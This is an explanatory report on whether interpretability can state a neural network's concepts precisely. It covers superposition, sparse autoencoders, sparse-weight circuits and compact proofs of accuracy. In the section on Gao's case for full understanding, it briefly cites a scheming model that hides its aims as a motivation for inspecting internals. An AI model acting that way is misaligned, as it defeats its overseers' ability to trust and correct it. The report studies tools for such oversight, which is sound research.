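# Whether explanations of a neural network can state its concepts precisely

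## What it means to explain a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Neural networks recognize faces, translate languages and write software, but nobody programmed them step by step to do so. Their developers can run them and measure their performance, but usually cannot say how they work. Researchers differ in what they want from an explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) reviewed papers that offered interpretable models and found that they used "interpretable" for several distinct ideas, which few of the papers defined. Researchers also disagree about whether a person can state the concepts a network uses exactly and in readable form.

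### What a trained network is

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in each color, and passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons, and each neuron has its own set of numbers, called weights. The neuron multiplies each number it receives by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. A neuron that receives 0.8 and 0.3 and has the weights 2 and −1 computes 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 and passes the result to the next layer. These results are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The last layer gives a score to each possible answer, perhaps 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "no cat".

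Developers set a network's weights by training it on a large number of correctly labeled photographs. The weights start out random, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. One common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the score given to the right answer. A cat photograph with a "cat" score of 0.99 adds a loss of 0.01, and one with a score of 0.6 adds 0.51. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the right answer gets the top score, is a cruder measure because both photographs count as correct.

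The labels specify only the correct final output, so training can produce any intermediate arithmetic that lowers the loss, whether or not it detects whiskers. In older machine learning, researchers chose by hand which properties of the data a model would use. Modern networks form their own during training, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe them as grown rather than built. The properties a network learns can differ from those its developers had in mind. Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them might learn to call every orange object a basketball, and it would score well even on new photographs from the same source.

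Some of the distinctions that networks form are easy to recognize. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others, deeper in the network, that respond to wheels or dog heads. They also found neurons they had not expected, which respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. These made sense in hindsight, because a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces that pattern at its edge. In this report, a concept is a distinction that a network draws among its inputs and uses to compute its output.

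### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a part or pattern of the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. It can be a single neuron or a fixed mixture of several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make "stand for" more precise with conditions adapted from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation. For a "cat" feature, the activations must carry information about whether the photograph contains a cat. The network must use that information, so that erasing it makes the answers worse. The pattern must also be able to represent the input wrongly. If a researcher copies the "cat" activations into the network while it processes a picture of a dog, the network should become more likely to mistake the dog for a cat.

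A circuit is a small set of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behavior. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that detects cars. A neuron in a middle layer takes input from earlier wheel and window detectors and responds when wheels are at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows are at the top.

The next layer is harder to interpret because InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Another neuron in the network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these share some subtle visual trait and concluded that they do not, because the images they generated to excite the neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

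Their explanation is superposition, the storage of features across shared neurons, presumably because the network has more features than neurons. For example, a layer with only two activations, which can be plotted as a point on a plane, can store three features in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, one multiplies the point's coordinates by the feature's coordinates and adds the results. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, which a cutoff at zero removes. When the first two features occur together, the point moves to (0.5, 0.87) and each of them reads 0.5, half its proper strength. The scheme therefore works for features that seldom appear in the same input, such as cars and dogs. Larger layers can store far more features relative to their size, because a space of *n* dimensions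 has only *n* directions at exact right angles but exponentially many that are nearly so.

Neurons with several meanings are common in language models too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues, who found about 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Such neurons make circuits harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

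Sparse autoencoders are a popular attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites the activations for a given input as a long list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each position in the list corresponds to one candidate feature in a large dictionary, and training favors accurate rebuilding with few nonzero entries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition. The rebuilding is also imperfect, and the Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it saw no sign of the error going away.

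A network may make no use of a feature that is active on photographs of cats. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) raises this problem for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept off a network's activations. A probe can succeed by using a correlation that plays no part in the network's computation. Researchers usually check for this by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the activations and seeing what changes. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bau and colleagues in which switching off the "tree" units of an image-generating network produced scenes with fewer trees. Ablation can also test a whole circuit. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes overwriting everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and checking that the behavior remains.

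### Two things an explanation can deliver

Imagine a network that sorts photographs into "cat" and "no cat" and is right 95% of the time.

A concept explanation states which concepts a network uses and how it combines them. For example, a researcher studying a network's concept of "cat" might find features for pointed ears, whiskers and fur, and a later neuron that adds them up, giving the ears double weight. The explanation might also show that the concept unexpectedly includes foxes and excludes hairless cat breeds.

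Her colleague wants to know why the network's accuracy is 95% and not 70%. If half of the photographs contain a cat, and the network recognizes 94% of the cats and wrongly flags 4% of the other pictures, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.95. That sum explains very little, because the 94% and the 4% came from running the network and counting. A performance explanation would have to derive the rates of both successes and errors from the weights and from facts about the photographs, such as how often a cat's ears are in view and how often a fox or a cushion produces nearly the same activations.

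Nobody can do this yet for large models. Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), gives the example of simple, randomly generated mathematics problems. Testing the language model GPT-5.6 on a batch of them shows that it solves them at a high rate, but nobody can predict that rate from an analysis of how the model works.

The two aims only partly overlap. In the basketball case, the concept explanation is one word, "orange". That word alone does not explain the high accuracy, which also depends on the photographs containing no oranges or traffic cones. Conversely, a derivation of the 95% could in principle use millions of small quantities, none of which corresponds to anything a person would recognize as an ear.

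### Clear and rigorous

Researchers also want an explanation to be clear and rigorous, whatever its aim. It is clear if a person can read and use it, and rigorous if it is precise enough that someone could check it against the network and find it wrong. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rigor. Conceptual rigor means well-defined terms, and epistemic rigor means proof and careful testing. Operational rigor means that a system performs reliably in use, which a network can do even without an explanation. An explanation that can fail a check needs the first two kinds, because its terms must be definite enough to yield a prediction and someone must be able to test that prediction.

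An explanation of a neural network can easily be rigorous without being clear. For any network *f* and any input *x*, one can write out every multiplication and addition that leads from *x* to the output *y*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation". It is a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*, but it is useless to a reader who wants to know why the network labeled a photograph "cat". Lipton lists being able to step through every calculation in reasonable time as one meaning of a transparent model, and for a very small model that may be enough. But if a network performs a billion multiplications per photograph, a person who did one every second would need about 32 years, and the next photograph would have a different trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the problem using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. The trace describes the implementation,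 which researchers already know completely, but they still lack the algorithm, which is the procedure that the arithmetic carries out.

Proofs about performance can have the same defect. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a brute-force proof of a network's accuracy that checks every possible input. Such a proof gives an exact figure but is enormously long.

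An explanation can also be clear without being rigorous. Anyone can understand "This is the cat neuron", but it may be false. Such labels often come from measurements that allow a loose match between neuron and concept. In network dissection, a method of Bau and colleagues that Lee and colleagues explain in detail, researchers start with images in which people have outlined the objects. They mark the region of each image where a neuron is strongly active, then divide the area where this region and the outlined object overlap by the total area the two cover. Suppose that in one image a cat's head covers 80 pixels, the active region covers 100, and 60 pixels belong to both. The score is 60 / 120 = 0.5. If scores across the whole collection are similar and the threshold is below 0.5, the neuron gets the label "cat head", even though 40 of every 100 active pixels lie outside the cat's head.

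A rigorous label would make a definite claim, such as "This neuron is active only when the photograph contains a cat." That claim is false for the InceptionV1 neuron with three meanings, which also responds to the fronts of cars. "A cat's face, a cat's legs or the front of a car" is more accurate but less useful, and it still omits how strongly the neuron responds to each and what else activates it weakly. Every correction adds a clause, and the list may grow until it is as unwieldy as the trace.

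An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the network computes, and this also has a weaker and a stronger standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's. If every cat in a collection of photographs sits on a sofa, "it detects sofas" and "it detects whiskers" predict the same answers on that collection, but at most one of them describes what happens inside the network.

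Researchers disagree about whether a single explanation can be both clear and rigorous, and there are three main views. Supporters of ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the research program that Gao defends, aim for a full human understanding of how networks work, in statements exact enough to test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano directs, seeks mathematical explanations of why networks behave as they do. ARC accepts in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that these explanations may be as large and unreadable as the networks themselves. The Google DeepMind team thinks that near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach and that a partial understanding is enough if it proves useful.

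## The view that a network's concepts can be stated exactly

Supporters of ambitious mechanistic interpretability believe that a trained network runs on definite procedures built from definite concepts, and that people can find these and write them down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this belief on philosophical grounds. Under their Explanatory View Hypothesis, a network contains implicit explanations of its own behavior, which researchers can extract and understand.

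### Why there should be something to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from generalization, a network's ability to give right answers on inputs that were not in its training data. Generalization depends on regularities, and regularities make data compressible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a thousand recorded positions of a pendulum. A network that generalizes must likewise contain something closer to the equation than to the thousand positions. They call the ideal account of a network's behavior in terms of this learned structure its "ur-explanation", which gives researchers something definite for a faithful explanation to match.

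Researchers cannot compare their explanations directly with the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adapt an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that a network's success on new inputs would also be a miracle if its activations corresponded to nothing in the world. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at layer after layer, even when the researcher deliberately alters them, it would be a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong.

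This argument supports only the conclusion that a successful explanation is approximately right, which is weaker than exactness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks have memorized answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. The argument does not show that people could understand the structure once they found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat that claim as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and leave the arguments for it to future work.

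### Four conditions on an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations. One is that they be model-level, meaning they concern the network and not the software around it. For example, a chatbot consists of a network, a procedure for choosing words from the network's output scores, and often tools such as a calculator. "It got the sum right because it used the calculator" may be true, but it explains the system and not the network.

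An explanation must also be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist. Suppose someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. The explanation gives causes in the right order, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example from machine learning is a theory by Varma and colleagues about why some networks suddenly begin to generalize late in training. The theory relies on the "efficiency" of competing circuits, which is a hypothesized quantity rather than a part of the network.

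The causal-mechanistic condition requires an explanation to give an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. It excludes correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, which probably exists because hot weather increases both. It also excludes appeals to general laws, such as "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated." A mechanistic explanation would say that the heated atoms vibrate more strongly, which increases their average spacing and lengthens the rod. By this standard, detecting "cat" from a network's activations with a probe is not yet an explanation.

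Finally, an explanation must be falsifiable. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" fails because it is compatible with any weather at all.

The full trace of a network's arithmetic passes all four tests, although people learn little from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore add a list of virtues that make one valid explanation better than another. They consider the most important to be simplicity, fruitfulness (success in predicting things that were unknown when the explanation was proposed) and being hard to vary. They define an explanation *E* as hard to vary if no small edit to it increases log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *P*(data | *E*) is the probability that *E* gives to the observations and *k*(*E*) measures the complexity of *E*.

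The Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter misses her daughter is falsifiable. It implies that winter arrives everywhere at once, which is false, since Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But a storyteller could replace Demeter with another goddess without changing any prediction. The theory that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes winter is much harder to alter in this way, because every detail contributes to its predictions. The arithmetic trace fails on simplicity because it doesn't compress the network's computation at all.

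### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made the practical case for the research program in late 2025 by comparing it to using a debugger. A programmer with faulty code can add commands that print a few values as it runs, guess at the cause and try again. Each attempt yields a little information, which may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the code and inspect its internal state, which often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks researchers who study a model only through its behavior are like the programmer using print commands. The difficulty is greatest when two hypotheses predict the same behavior, for example that a model is honest and that it is scheming (hiding its real aims until it can act on them).

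He also hopes that understanding will outlast the models it came from. Future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so a safety technique that works today may stop working. Developers who know why it works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail than those who found it by trial and error.

Gao argues that researchers can make steady progress toward "full understanding" without defining it. He says developers have made rapid progress in AI capabilities without an agreed definition of general intelligence because they had useful partial measures, and he proposes similar measures for interpretability. To test a description of a feature, researchers can use it to predict when the feature will be active, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and see whether the network's performance falls. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, a demanding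 replacement test, or a successor to it.

Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers have devised. He sees this as room for improvement and wants the field to reward work that passes a stricter test, even when the resulting circuit looks no more impressive than earlier ones. But a test that every technique fails cannot rank them, so in practice researchers use weaker tests.

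### Networks trained to be readable

Gao's main evidence that the program is advancing comes from his own team. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero.

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. Each layer in turn reads from these channels and adds its results back. Some layers consist of neurons, which process one token at a time, and others of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of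 its value the head copies.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix (the table of weights that connects one set of units to another) and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left. A neuron in such a model has very few connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections that could be used elsewhere, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

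The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They gave an on-off switch to every node, meaning a very small part of the model such as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. An automatic procedure adjusted the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. It aimed for a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation over the training data, so it could no longer carry information about the current input. As a further check, the team froze only the circuit and left the rest of the model running, and performance on the task fell sharply.

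### A circuit with nine connections

One of the tasks is to close a string, which in Python is a piece of text between single or double quotation marks. The closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

In the first layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind, so it detects quotes. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it records the type. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head copies mostly from the opening mark.

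As a made-up example, suppose the match between query and key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. The head raises *e* to the power of each match and divides by the total, so the opening mark's share is 403 / (403 + 4) = 0.99. If the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs roughly +0.99 or −0.99, and the sign determines which closing mark the model prefers.

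This is the kind of statement researchers in this program want. It describes every part and its function, and it would be wrong if, for instance, the second neuron had the same sign on both marks. Gao and colleagues are confident of it for this task, but only some of the nodes keep a single meaning across the training data as a whole.

Their circuit for nested lists was a better test because it predicted mistakes the model would make. The model has to end a simple list with one closing bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another applies a threshold to the result. A simple list with one open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the model should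 wrongly end it with one closing bracket.

Gao and colleagues tested the complete model, with nothing frozen, on long nested lists, and it made this mistake. They also made it close a simple list twice by placing a comment with an unmatched bracket earlier in the code. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. An explanation that only summarized the original examples could not have predicted these failures, so the circuit is fruitful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

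Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, "dense" models with the same loss on the training data. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model better. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

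### Comparison with the 2022 circuit

Gao measures progress against a well-known earlier result. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

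They traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together carry out three steps. Some heads detect that a name, here "John", has already occurred. Others use that signal to turn attention away from the repeated name. A third group copies the remaining name. The circuit also had parts that a person would be unlikely to design. Some heads made the right answer less likely, and "backup" heads began to copy names only after the researchers disabled the heads that usually did so.

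Wang and colleagues did not explain the layers of neurons, although the model could not do the task when they removed all of these layers except the first. Their circuit also failed the hardest of their tests for missing and unnecessary parts.

The 26 heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, while Gao counts about half a dozen channels and neurons in the new circuits for behaviors he considers roughly as complex. The new ablations are also stricter. Wang and colleagues froze the rest of the model at its average activations on sentences with the same structure but unrelated names, so the frozen parts could still supply information about grammar. Gao and colleagues used averages over all the training data, which did not supply that information.

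However, closing a string is arguably easier than finding an indirect object. Remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string is more like finding an indirect object, because both tasks require the model to carry information from one mention of a word to another. The circuit for this task uses seven channels in two attention heads, still far fewer than 1,664, but Gao and colleagues present it as only partly interpretable.

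### What later tests found

The team explained three simple-looking circuits by hand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled single nonzero weights and tested whether they could briefly describe when each one matters. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model propose rules for those places, such as "after a quotation mark". Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a good rule, this should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover at most 25%.

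For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.004. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0005, which recovers 88% of the increase (0.0035 / 0.004). Restoring it only in the other places lowers the loss to 2.0036, which recovers 10%. The rule passes this test, but to count, it also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on text that wasn't used to write it.

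About 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues passed the test, as did about 10% in another sparse model trained on simple stories. In two dense models, 1.5% and 0.4% passed. Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but roughly 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still lacked a reliable short description. The test is also fairly lenient, because it requires a rule for when a weight matters but not an account of what the weight contributes.

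A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raised doubts about how the circuits were isolated. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, clearly on two of three language tasks and less clearly on the third. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, while the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. There was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense rule, so the search probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

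In another experiment, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. During the search, the names always belonged to people of opposite sex, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it could not have been using this shortcut. Yet many of the circuits found in repeated searches got almost all of these cases wrong. The replication's author blames the search procedure rather than sparse training, and thinks the circuits might have been more faithful if unused nodes had been frozen at their average instead of at zero. Still, a small, readable circuit that does the task may differ from the one the model uses, and telling them apart takes further tests.

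### Whether the results apply to existing models

One objection is that Gao and colleagues explained models they had built to be explainable. People need to understand the models companies deploy, and these are dense. Gao and colleagues agree that their method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. Gao concedes that this complicates the comparison with the 2022 circuit, but he expects researchers can extend the technique to existing models.

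The team made a start with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to indicate a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit meant to make the model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. The dense models' failures on long nested lists also suggest that the two kinds of model share some mechanisms.

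In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate an existing weight matrix *W* by the product of two mostly zero matrices, *A* and *B*, instead of training a new model. This creates a row of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs through *A* and a few outputs through *B*. Researchers can then rank these units by their importance for a task and freeze the less important ones. In tests on several models, including one with 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units generally needed fewer connections than circuits from competing methods to reach the same performance.

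That weakens the objection without removing it. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in the largest model. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices only in GPT-2 small, and there they had to retune the remaining numbers to keep errors from accumulating. The product also only approximates the original weights. Even a circuit with few connections may still contain units whose meaning nobody can state.

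### Whether anyone could hold all the detail

A commenter on Gao's essay objected that the goal of full understanding is out of reach if it means that some person can answer any question about a model, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold. Looking up the relevant part of the model for each question would not be enough. To be certain of an answer, the person would also have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowledge of the whole.

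The supporter could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter doubts even this, citing complications like those in the 2022 circuit. If a researcher disables the usual name-copying heads, the backup heads take over, so the researcher may see little change and wrongly conclude that the usual heads do not matter. The commenter adds that someone who settles for less than certainty is close to the pragmatic view that partial understanding is enough.

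Explaining circuits by hand is also very slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each one. At nine connections a day, one person would need about 3,000 years to explain a model with ten million nonzero weights. When Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it could scale to something like a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

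Supporters have some hope for automation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's procedure already describes weights without human inspection, and Gao and colleagues expect sparse circuits to give such tools simpler material. Gao also thinks that small models may contain recurring patterns, so fully explaining one model would shorten the work on the next. Another commenter argued that people should judge the program by where it could lead after ten years of work, perhaps with a great deal of AI labor.

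These replies deal with the labor better than with the demand for certainty. If automated tools produced a correct description of every part of a large model, a person could look up parts of it but could not survey the whole. Gao and colleagues suggest the smaller goal of building a sparse model that is bridged to a frontier model only on an important kind of behavior, such as deception. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit the program no matter how much labor went into it.

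## Explaining performance with proofs and a count of surprise

An explanation that no person could read might still account for a network's performance. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* presents this as the more modest goal, because finding any explanation should be easier than finding one people can understand. Suppose researchers want to know why the words "happy" and "smile" go together in the output of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). The explanation might contain just as many numbers. A computer could still search for it while training the model, provided researchers had first defined what counts as an explanation and how to score one.

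Researchers can score explanations by turning them into mathematical proofs. In *40* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the researcher Jason Gross recalled that OpenAI had used one language model to label the neurons of another, but it was hard to tell how much to trust the labels. If an AI system instead proved that the network reaches a certain accuracy, people could grade the system's understanding by the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees, both of which are hard to fake.

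### A network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a very small transformer in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input and has to output the largest. It has a single attention head, no layers of neurons, and a direct connection from the last number to the output. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

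The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the input is 12, 50, 30, 47, the 50 gets 98% of the total attention, about 41 times as much as the 47, so the head's output is almost entirely "50".

This is a good concept explanation, and it suggests that the network should usually be right, but it doesn't establish how often. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, the 50 gets only about 77% of the attention, and the answer then depends on details of the copying, which a performance explanation has to account for.

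Each of the team's proofs combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from the network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program. They do not count the time researchers spend studying the network to find the proof.

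### From brute force to shorter proofs

The brute-force proof checks all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs and requires no understanding of the network. The trivial proof, at the other extreme, takes no work but shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of every network. Gross pointed out to Filan that someone who knows nothing about the network can also get results in between. If they check half of the possible inputs and the network is right on all of them, they have proved that its accuracy is at least 50% with half the work. Understanding the network should make it possible to prove a higher bound with the same work, or the same bound with less.

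The team's "cubic" proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. It simplifies an input by keeping the largest number and the last number and filling the remaining places with these or with one other number from the input. For example, 12, 50, 30, 47 can become 12, 50, 12, 47 or 30, 50, 30, 47. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is also right on the original. Each simplified version contains at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of 64 instead of the fourth power. The proof also assumes the least favorable order of the numbers, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because the network almost ignores order.

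The team devised 102 proof strategies in all. The table gives the average guarantee over the 151 networks for some of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without regrouping | about 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |
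| Trivial | none | 0% |

The two sub-cubic proofs have about the same length, but one makes better use of what the team knew. A proof this short can use only two of the relevant numbers at a time, so it has to assume the worst case for each part of the calculation separately. In a made-up example, the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two terms. When the largest number is 20, the terms are 10 and 1, and when it is 50, they are 1 and 10. The lead is 11 in both cases. But each term can be as low as 1, so a proof that treats them separately can guarantee a lead of only 2, as though the largest number could be 50 and 20 at once. A researcher who knows that the second term depends almost entirely on the largest number can move its average value into the first term before taking the worst case, which raises the guarantee to 11. In the real networks, this regrouping doubled the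 guarantee.

The comparison shows why a short proof with a tight bound is evidence of understanding. To shorten a proof, a researcher has to treat many inputs as a single case, and the guarantee stays high only if the network processes them in much the same way. Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves to be filled in by observation. The brute-force proof leaves about 2³⁰ (64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs), while the cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, or 16,000. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which attention depended more purely on the size of the number, as the explanation requires.

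A proof of this kind is also a very strict ablation. Gao's team used average values, but a proof in effect sets everything the explanation leaves out to the values that would hurt performance most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, regardless of how researchers arrived at it.

The amount of computation saved over brute force grows with the size of the problem. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4%.

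### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

The guaranteed accuracy falls to 70%, although the true accuracy is above 99% and the explanation of the network is nearly right. The drop comes from the small part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

Multiplying several matrices together gives the attention strengths. The product contains one dominant pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next. To save operations, a proof can keep only the dominant pattern in each of the original matrices and calculate a limit on the leftovers' possible effect without multiplying them out. The leftovers are small and look like noise. But when Gross and colleagues assumed that they combined in the worst possible way, the limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

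Suppose 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1 from the right answer's lead. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1, whereas it would be 10 if they all had the same sign. A right answer that leads by 3 is almost certainly safe, but the proof has to count it as wrong unless someone checks the signs, which is the work the shorter proof was meant to avoid. If the result then passes through another step with its own leftover terms, the exaggeration multiplies.

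Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that tried to train the noise away. But some of the noise comes from circuits that are useful on other inputs, so it has to stay. Superposition also relies on directions that are nearly at right angles, and proving this for 10,000 particular directions would mean comparing about 50 million pairs. Gross knew of no method that needed much less computation, unless the directions were arranged systematically or someone solved open problems in computer science. Still, he had not met anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. A more pessimistic speculation in the 2024 paper is that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

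### Proofs for other networks

Layers of neurons are harder to summarize than attention because each neuron replaces negative totals with zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a layer of 512 neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. The exact area is

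∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs from −π to π, *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer, *k* is one of a handful of frequencies the network uses, and ReLU is the neurons' cutoff at zero. The right-hand side is greatest when *c* equals *a* + *b*, so the network favors the right answer. There are standard ways to limit how far a set of rectangles can be from the true area. The team used one to get a meaningful bound on the layer's error with an amount of work proportional to its number of parameters, and did not have to run all 59² = 3,481 inputs.

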